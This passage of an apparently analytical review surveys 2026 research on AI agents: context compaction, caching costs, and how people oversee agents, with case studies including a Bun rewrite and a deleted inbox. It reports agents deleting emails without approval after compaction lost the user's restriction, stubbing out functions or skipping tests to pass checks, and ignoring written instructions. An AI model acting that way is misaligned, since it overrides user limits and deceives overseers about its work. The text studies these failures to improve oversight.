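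The researchers then marked each step at which an agent was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, the agent was more likely to give up in those with more of these steps. Hard questions produce more failed steps, so this alone doesn't prove that a record of failure makes the model give up. Prompting the agent up to twice to keep searching barely helped, reducing the rate at which GLM-4.7 gave up on BrowseComp questions from 58.2% to 57.8%.

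Shortening the context worked much better. Xia and colleagues tried seven methods. Three summarised the history, three discarded old tool results (one also used summaries), and one had the main agent delegate searches to sub-agents, which each started with a clean context and returned a summary. The table shows four of these methods with Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. The remaining runs ended in confident wrong answers.

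| Method | Right answer | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | No answer | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| All but the latest tool result discarded at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| Tool results kept only from the last three turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

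All seven methods made the agents search more, though none includes an instruction to continue. They remove much of the record of failed searches. This is the study's best evidence that the context itself contributes to agents giving up, because the questions and the model stayed the same.

Most of the extra searching was fruitless, though. With summaries, the share of runs that ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer fell by 51 percentage points, but the share of right answers rose by only 11.6. Runs that produced no answer, typically because they reached the study's limit of 100 turns, made up most of the difference. Someone who pays for each search might prefer an agent that gives up after 20 calls.

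The best method depended on the model. Sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy across the three sets from 54.4% to 64.9%, the largest gain of any method. For GLM-4.7, they were the worst of the seven methods, though they still raised its average accuracy from 51.8% without trimming to 57.5%.

Xia and colleagues also tried starting afresh without any plan. They ran each question eight times, discarded attempts that ended with the agent giving up or in doubt, and took the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5 reached 69.4% this way, compared with 64.9% when they kept every attempt. On the set where agents seldom gave up, repeated attempts matched or beat the best trimming methods for the same number of tool calls.

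### When the agent still needed the old text

How models use their history offers a plausible reason for masking. Zhang and colleagues measured attention in three configurations of search agents and found that 53.7% of it went to the agent's own earlier reasoning and only 25.6% to tool results, mostly the newest ones. An agent has usually already put what it needs from a page into its reasoning, so the page can be removed from the history.

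The tests used models of 4 to 284 billion parameters and masked all but the five latest tool results. Error messages stayed visible so that the agent could learn from them. Qwen3.5 35B gained the most, rising from 62.9% to 74.6% with a good search engine. With a weak search engine, gains were 2.7 to 6.6 points because the models had less useful evidence to find.

Stronger configurations gained less from masking on average, and some lost accuracy. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for this kind of search, fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0% on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer using the live web, but rose from 70.0% to 78.0% on another set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can already ignore irrelevant pages, so masking mostly removes evidence they would have used. One exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 80.5% without masking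 and still gained 3.8 points with it.

Masking can change many individual answers even when the average gain is near zero. With Qwen3.5 35B, it corrected about three wrong answers for each right answer it made wrong. With GPT-OSS 120B on the same questions, it corrected roughly as many answers as it made wrong, and the agent made 69 more tool calls per question. When masking made an answer wrong, the agent had typically spent many extra steps searching for pages it had already read.

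Programming agents show similar variation. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 combinations of what to remove, when and how much, in nearly 35,000 runs with three open models. On 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of reported software problems, Qwen3.5 35B solved 53.0% with its full history. With old tool results cleared, it solved 53.7% and used 43% fewer tokens. Summarising the whole history saved about as many tokens, but the model then solved only 42.0%.

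Of the 12 methods Satish and colleagues compared, 11 lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points on 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Some methods used a third of the tokens but took 20% to 80% longer. The researchers suspect that an agent fixing code can recover its place by reading the files it has changed, but that many command-line tasks leave no such record.

Two choices improved results for all three models on the programming problems. Keeping the latest steps word for word, instead of summarising everything, raised success by 7 to 9 points, and clearing tool results before writing the summary raised it by 8 to 10. The effect of other choices depended on the model. Clearing old results after every step hardly affected Qwen, but it reduced the success rate of another model, Devstral, from 55.7% to 38.7%.

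In the main comparison, trimming began at 13,000 to 21,000 tokens on the programming problems, far earlier than in most commercial harnesses. Trimming later usually helped in a smaller test with Qwen. The success rate rose from 50.7% to 62.7% when summarising began at 20,000 tokens instead of 10,000. The losses from trimming may therefore be smaller in products that wait until the context window is nearly full, although each summary then has to leave out more.

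A fixed threshold can also interrupt an agent in the middle of a job. *Active Context Compression* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to summarise its history. On one of five programming tasks, it explored the code, summarised what it had learned and made the fix, using 57% fewer tokens than an agent that kept its full history. On another task, which needed repeated trial and error, the summaries sometimes dropped useful details that the agent had to find again. Both agents passed the tests on both tasks.

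Busch and colleagues gave seven newer models the same freedom, along with one paragraph advising them to summarise after finishing a substantial piece of work. Claude Opus 5.5 summarised three or four times per session, while Claude Haiku never did. With Opus, their harness succeeded about as often as Claude Code and cost 49% less than Claude Code's default settings. They ran only a few sessions and built the harness themselves, so the saving needs independent confirmation. Still, letting some models decide when to summarise now seems reasonable.

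### How a summary loses a restriction

Suppose a user writes, "Clean up old branches, but ask me before you delete any on the server." Hours later, the harness compacts the history to "Goal: clean up old branches. Done: local branches. Next: the 14 on the server." This summary describes the work well enough for the agent to continue easily, but it omits the requirement to ask before deleting, because that was neither the goal nor progress towards it. Instructions for writing such summaries typically ask for objectives, the current state and next steps.

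Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this after a user reported that an agent had deleted her email. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The user then sent a message like "continue," which did not authorise any deletion.

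The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. The sessions came from 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the final message, so they are less informative than 100 separate inboxes would be.

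Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that the researchers describe in detail, the summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. When that happens, repeating the restriction leaves the agent with a rule and a task description that contradict each other.

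In this case, trimming the context led to a failure of oversight. The user had put a human in the loop with an ordinary sentence, and compaction removed that sentence without notice. When the user types "continue," they mean to ask for more suggestions, but the agent may take the message as permission to delete. Even an attentive user could make this mistake, because the screen may not show that the rule is gone.

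The problem extends beyond inboxes. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research runs, and found that compaction preserved only 17% of them on average. In one set of tests, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share that survived from 9.1% to 22.0%. Instructions usually survived more often when they were near the end of the history or when the history was shorter.

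The chats are a harsh test because the researchers built each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a person might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied in the last. But results were also poor on programming tasks, where the best method preserved 28.6% of 126 naturally occurring restrictions.

Most of the summaries came from fairly small open models. GPT-5.4 mini preserved 98% of the instructions in its best setting but only 6.7% in its worst. Busch and colleagues told newer models to preserve facts and standing instructions, and all of them answered nearly every later question about planted facts. But their standing rules were easier to keep than a prohibition. One required the agent to end every reply with a certain code, so each reply put the code back into the context. Obeying a rule against deleting emails doesn't put the rule back into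 the context.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping restrictions in a separate list. A small model reads each user message and copies any restriction into the list, which the harness adds to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. In tests where a model chose between an action that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it, the share of right choices rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. However, the agent can still ignore an item on the list, which it can't do with a permission rule.

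### Why a shorter context can cost more

When an agent sends its history back to the model, most of it is the same as in the previous request. The discount for recently processed input covers this unchanged opening, called a cached prefix, because the provider has stored its computation. Each token's computation depends on everything before it, so if the harness changes something in the middle of the history, the stored computation remains valid only up to that point, and the user pays full price once for everything after it.

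Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate when a deletion pays for itself. Let *B* be the number of tokens removed, *S* the number of tokens after the removed text, *R* the number of requests still to come, and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Each later request saves *cB*, while the one-time cost is (1 − *c*)*S*. Removing the text saves money if

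*RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*

Suppose the harness deletes a tool result of 1,000 tokens that has 5,000 tokens after it, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. Each later request saves the price of 100 uncached tokens, but the deletion adds a one-time cost of 4,500 because the 5,000 tokens must be processed again at full price. The agent must make 45 more requests to break even. If it makes only ten, the deletion saves 1,000 of the 4,500 it cost.

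A larger discount on cached tokens makes trimming less worthwhile. In the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite, cached tokens cost between 2.5% and 10% of the full price. At 2.5%, the same deletion takes 195 requests to break even. Without a discount it pays off immediately, so researchers who count only tokens can end up recommending a method that raises the bill.

Masking old results one at a time is especially expensive when cached tokens are discounted, because each step changes the history at a new place. Yang and colleagues tested this on 201 programming problems, masking all but the latest ten results. When cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, masking raised costs by 116% for Qwen3.6 27B and 87% for Qwen3-Coder. With no discount, it lowered them by 19% and 25%. Masking did not detectably change how many problems either model solved.

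A deletion pays off sooner when it removes more text at once. If the harness waits until it can delete ten old results together, totaling 10,000 tokens, and the same 5,000 tokens follow them, the deletion pays off after five requests. Yang and colleagues built a version of masking that acts only when their formula predicts a saving. It nearly eliminated the extra cost, but the two models still cost 2% to 3% more to run than with no masking.

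The formula predicted savings for Qwen3.6 that didn't materialise because it assumes that trimming won't change what the agent does. When the researchers recalculated the bill using the agent's original actions, the improved version of masking lowered it. In actual runs, the agent took more steps and reread some of what it had lost. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness they tested was cheaper than leaving the history alone across the whole range of current prices. GLM-4.7 Flash came closest, because its runs averaged 171 steps and so had more requests over which to recover the cost. Some forms of masking cut its bill by 13% to 17% when cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price.

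Compaction can recover its cost faster because it leaves little text to process. Suppose a history of 100,000 tokens is replaced by a summary of 3,000, and output tokens cost five times as much as full-price input. Rereading the history to write the summary costs as much as 10,000 full-price input tokens, writing it costs 15,000, and processing the summary for the first time adds 2,700. Each later request then saves 9,700, so the summary pays for itself by the third request. This may be why Opus 5.5 cost less in Busch and colleagues' harness, where it made a few large cuts after finishing pieces of work.

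Smaller and more frequent summaries can lose this advantage. In Yang and colleagues' tests, summarising raised the cost by 22% for Qwen3.6 and 28% for Qwen3-Coder, but lowered it by 19% for Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8 also solved 7.8 percentage points fewer problems with summaries, so part of the saving may have come from doing the work less well. The researchers ran these open models on their own servers and applied prices afterwards. A company's actual bill would also depend on how long its provider keeps the stored computation.

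## What usage records and interviews show about oversight

Most participants in the oversight experiments worked on tasks that someone else had set. Companies that sell or use agents have records of people supervising agents on their own work, where mistakes have consequences.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message to the point where the agent stops.

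Both rates can rise because interrupting partly replaces refusing. A new user can refuse when the agent asks permission to delete the wrong branches, but an experienced user who has turned off the prompts has to notice what the agent is about to do and stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

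The records fit that account, but they also fit others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study also compares different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its release in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic reports the two rates separately, so some users may have turned approval off and stopped looking, while others did most of the interrupting.

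Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest that they were less vigilant than someone monitoring for danger. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

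Most turns were also too short for anyone to walk away, with a median of about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January.

### Questions from the agent

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for passwords or access (12%) and to get approval (11%).

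In the experiments on missing information, agents often failed to notice that they needed to ask. The usage records can't show whether Claude Code does better in practice, because logs don't mark when the agent should have asked and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This is close to the division Morris expects, with people in the "why loop" and agents running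 much of the "how loop."

Among novices in the subject, 15% of sessions with the agent reached a verified success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among users of intermediate skill or above. However, the model's ratings of expertise were based partly on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so some of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from careful supervision.

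Anthropic knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models, because it sees their tool calls one at a time and can't join them into sessions. In a sample of nearly a million calls, a model estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because manual checks showed that the model sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. However, companies may also review results afterwards, where Anthropic can't see it. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, though some may have been tests.

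### What an approval rate can prove

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's security newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* took an earlier figure of 93% as a sign that human review wasn't working as intended. Anthropic says more cautiously that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

But a perfect reviewer could also approve 97% of prompts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are for actions that nobody should allow. A user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does a user who refuses 30 at random, but the second user catches only about one of the bad actions. In the earlier reviewer formula, the share of refusals is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and the log records only this total. Finding *c* requires knowing which actions were bad. The experiment with 1,053 testers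 planted a command known to be dangerous, so its 13.6% blocking rate is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that nobody had to approve. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Many of the rules were so broad that they exempted doubtful commands as well as routine ones. If people had exempted only routine commands, the commands that still needed approval would probably have been more doubtful than average, which would make a 97% approval rate more worrying.

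Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, and Anthropic takes the contrast with permission prompts as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. This may well be true, since a plan is easier to read than a command and arrives before any work is done. But a plan also contains many decisions, so users could reject plans more often even if they are no more critical of each step than of each prompt. For example, a user with an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). People may also reject a plan because they have thought of a better feature, which has little to do with safety. Still, the figure shows that users don't accept everything an agent proposes.

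### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live service's database.

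At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level tested. This comparison is the most direct evidence from real work on whether removing the human check does harm, but three of its features could distort the result.

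Auto mode was not yet the default, so users chose the mode themselves. If they followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, manual sessions involved production systems more often. Equally careful checks would then let through more serious harm in manual sessions, which would bias the comparison against manual review. If people gave auto mode their largest jobs, the bias could be against auto mode instead.

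The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems also flagged sessions in which the classifier had blocked an attempt. Anthropic publishes neither the number of flagged sessions nor the rules for flagging them.

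A subtler problem is that the grading model may share the classifier's tendency to infer consent the user never gave. If it does, it will count the harm as requested and leave the case out of the 2.4%. People who approve a bad command have usually made a different kind of mistake, which the grader is less likely to repeat.

Some of the harmful commands behind the 6.3% may have run without anybody seeing a prompt, because a user's broad rules stay in force in manual mode, while auto mode suspends them. The figure therefore doesn't measure only how well people read prompts. Careless rules are a real disadvantage of manual mode as people use it, but they are a different problem from careless approvals.

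The result agrees with the experiment on testers, which makes it more believable. Anthropic could measure the difference properly by switching auto mode on for randomly chosen accounts and comparing the harm across all their sessions, flagged or not, with the harm in other accounts.

### How developers say they oversee agents

Interviews can provide some of the information that logs lack. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews were in July and August 2025, so they describe agents that are now more than a year old.

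The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some configured it carefully, for instance by listing things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. One called the project's instruction file "the most important asset." They also drafted plans with the agent, divided the work into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. One had learned not to let an agent work through a whole project unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and contradict it hours later in another. This fits the usage records, in which people make most of the planning decisions and reject many plans.

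The developers did very little during a run. Most never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so he stopped it, improved the prompt and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip monitoring because they mostly delegated small tasks, many of which took about a minute or less. The developers' accounts also give a reason to doubt that frequent interruptions indicate active monitoring, since a person can notice that an agent is taking too long without watching it closely.

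Most of the oversight they described happened after the agent had finished. They read the changes, ran tests and sometimes asked another model to judge the result. They checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code and understood it only superficially. If they asked for a correction, they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

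To save effort, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and the names of functions for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Each shortcut fails predictably. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. The last shortcut is the most worrying, since people check least where they are least able to notice an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit." Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

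Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, rather than laziness. They didn't measure how many errors each shortcut lets through, so a developer who relies on good tests may miss few errors. The interviewer asked separately about the time before, during and after a run, which partly determined how the findings are organised. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same reliance on plans and tests, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

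### People who step in during long tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents doing much larger tasks for the company's own research staff. In the preceding six months, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. A model judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

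OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable human steering to succeed. The figure is consistent with this, but it counts tasks in which somebody stepped in, and some of those might have succeeded anyway, for example if a researcher stepped in to add a new idea or save the agent time. Somewhat less than half of the successes involved no intervention, so agents sometimes finished half a day's work or more by themselves. But a count of successes doesn't show how risky it is to leave an agent unattended, because that depends on how many unattended tasks failed.

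The same researchers have less and less time to supervise each agent. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Even if its staff had done nothing but watch agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached that goal, and it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

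The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. The table converts the percentages into counts, with the starting volume set to 100 pull requests, and assumes that the shares and volumes cover the same periods.

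| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human review that included a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. As with permission prompts, an approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer read nothing. Some of this change was deliberate, because the company began sending certain pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

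Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. The measures may also be too coarse, because they miss service failures, undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They studied a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, where the adjustment was probably easier than elsewhere.

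The drop in human review extended beyond AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review began, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

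Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may have caused most of it. Among "fleet operators," presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than that of others.

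*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests produced with AI closed without an explicit review. Review matters more when contributors don't know the code well, yet pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

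## Reported successes and failures of agents working alone

Single cases can show how an agent working alone succeeded or failed, but not how often this happens. They can show which decisions a person kept, which ones the agent made, and what took the place of a reviewer.

### A score in place of a reviewer

Karpathy's autoresearch project, released in March 2026, gives an agent a short program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains a model for exactly five minutes and looks at the score. According to Karpathy's announcement, quoted on the website Garry's List, the agent tries changes to the model's architecture and training settings and saves better versions of the program as it finds them.

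Karpathy chose the score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it didn't see in training. Lower is better:

bits per byte = (bits per token × number of tokens) / number of bytes

Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and needs 4 bits per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and needs 4.8 bits per token. The second model needs more bits per token but only 960 bits in total, compared with 1,000 for the first, so it gets the better score, 0.96 bits per byte against 1.0.

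Karpathy also set the time limit. A larger network takes longer over each training step, so it completes fewer steps within the limit and has to learn enough from them to be worth its size. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent decides what to change. The data and the scoring code are in a separate file that stays the same, because an agent that could edit them might improve its score by making the test easier.

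A person who approved each edit would add very little here, because they would have to guess whether the edit helps, while a five-minute training run measures it. The loop can run at most 12 experiments an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night.

Checking the results at the end is more useful. If the agent tries 100 worthless changes and each has a 5% chance of scoring better by luck, it will keep about five of them. Even a change that does help in a five-minute run may do nothing in a run that lasts days. Anyone who wants to use the results should repeat the promising experiments and try them at a larger scale.

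### A million lines of code and an existing test suite

In May 2026, agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. The Zig programming language requires developers to release memory explicitly, and many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from forgetting to do so or doing it twice. Rust catches many of these mistakes before a program can run.

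Sumner has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can check some of his claims. He writes that Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June, and Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than any the project had released.

Sumner made the main design decisions before the agents wrote any code. He decided that they would translate the whole program at once and keep its structure, so that the team could still maintain it. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude saved the answers in a guide. Agents then prepared a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

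The port used about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at a time. Typically, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

The test suite largely defined what counted as a correct result. It didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Each failure gave the agents something specific to fix, and in two days the number of test files with failures dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms. He also checked manually that the tests were running, because an agent can get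 rid of a failure by skipping the test.

The change added 1,009,272 lines, too many for anyone to review in the ordinary way. Reading them at one line per second would take 280 hours, longer than the 264 hours the whole port took. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the Zig original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two.

Sumner also read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and when he found a problem, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code himself. This is what Morris means by working "on the loop." About two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a copy of the code began to interfere with one another's unsaved changes, so Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible. Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, the agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, which the compiler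 accepts. The tests would probably have exposed many of these later, but Sumner noticed first and gave the reviewers a stricter rule about workarounds. The problem stopped within hours.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, a line that checked a condition also updated the records Bun uses to reload a web page during development. Rust removes such checks from the released version of a program, so the update disappeared too. The Zig and Rust lines look almost identical, and a human reviewer could easily have missed the difference.

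A person would have had a better chance of catching another fault. An agent had set a size to 64 and marked the value as temporary in a comment. The value reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. Anyone who read the comment could have asked about the value, but they would first have had to find the comment among a million lines.

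According to Sumner, the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. Users may still find more faults in the new code, which is only a few months old, so the comparison of 128 with 19 is not final. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, even though about 92% of the input tokens came from the cache.

This is good evidence that agents can translate a very large program if they have an old version to copy and a thorough set of tests. It is much weaker evidence that they can write a new program of that size. The Zig code already defined nearly all of Bun's intended behavior, and most projects have no comparable reference to work from.

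### Sound engineering and two rejected papers

Research has no test suite that an agent can use to check whether it has answered the question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data.

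An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers set the question and helped choose the budget, and the agent picked the hypotheses, data and experiments. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

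The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that the whole approach doesn't work, a conclusion that one human reviewer called "a huge leap." Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

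Approval prompts probably wouldn't have changed this, because the agents' commands were mostly reasonable. Criticism alone didn't help much either. Other AI models read the drafts as conference reviewers would, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors made later. In the Bun port, a reviewer's objection usually concerned a particular piece of code, and the tests could show whether a fix had broken anything. Here the objection was that the research design was weak, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

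A researcher who checked on the agent on the second day might have sent it back to an idea it had abandoned too early. The experiment didn't test this, but it seems the most promising way for a human to help with this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time alone would have been enough.

The agents also stopped following some of their written instructions. They cut short the exploration they had been told to do and exceeded the page limit, and only one used the paid review available to both. Kirgis and colleagues attribute part of this to compaction, which fits the experiments on lost restrictions. The bug in the harness may also have contributed, since it reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. However, the researchers saw the same kinds of failure in both runs.

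Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers are also, by their own account, known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may do better. The task may have encouraged bad papers, because it required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

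The design does avoid a bias that affects many reported successes. Someone can submit dozens of AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the one that gets accepted. Kirgis and colleagues reported both of their main runs and described two earlier trial runs whose papers were too poor to send to the authors.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported on 23 February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. In her posts, which Willison reproduces, she says she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The inbox was so large that the harness compacted the agent's history, which she believes removed her instruction.

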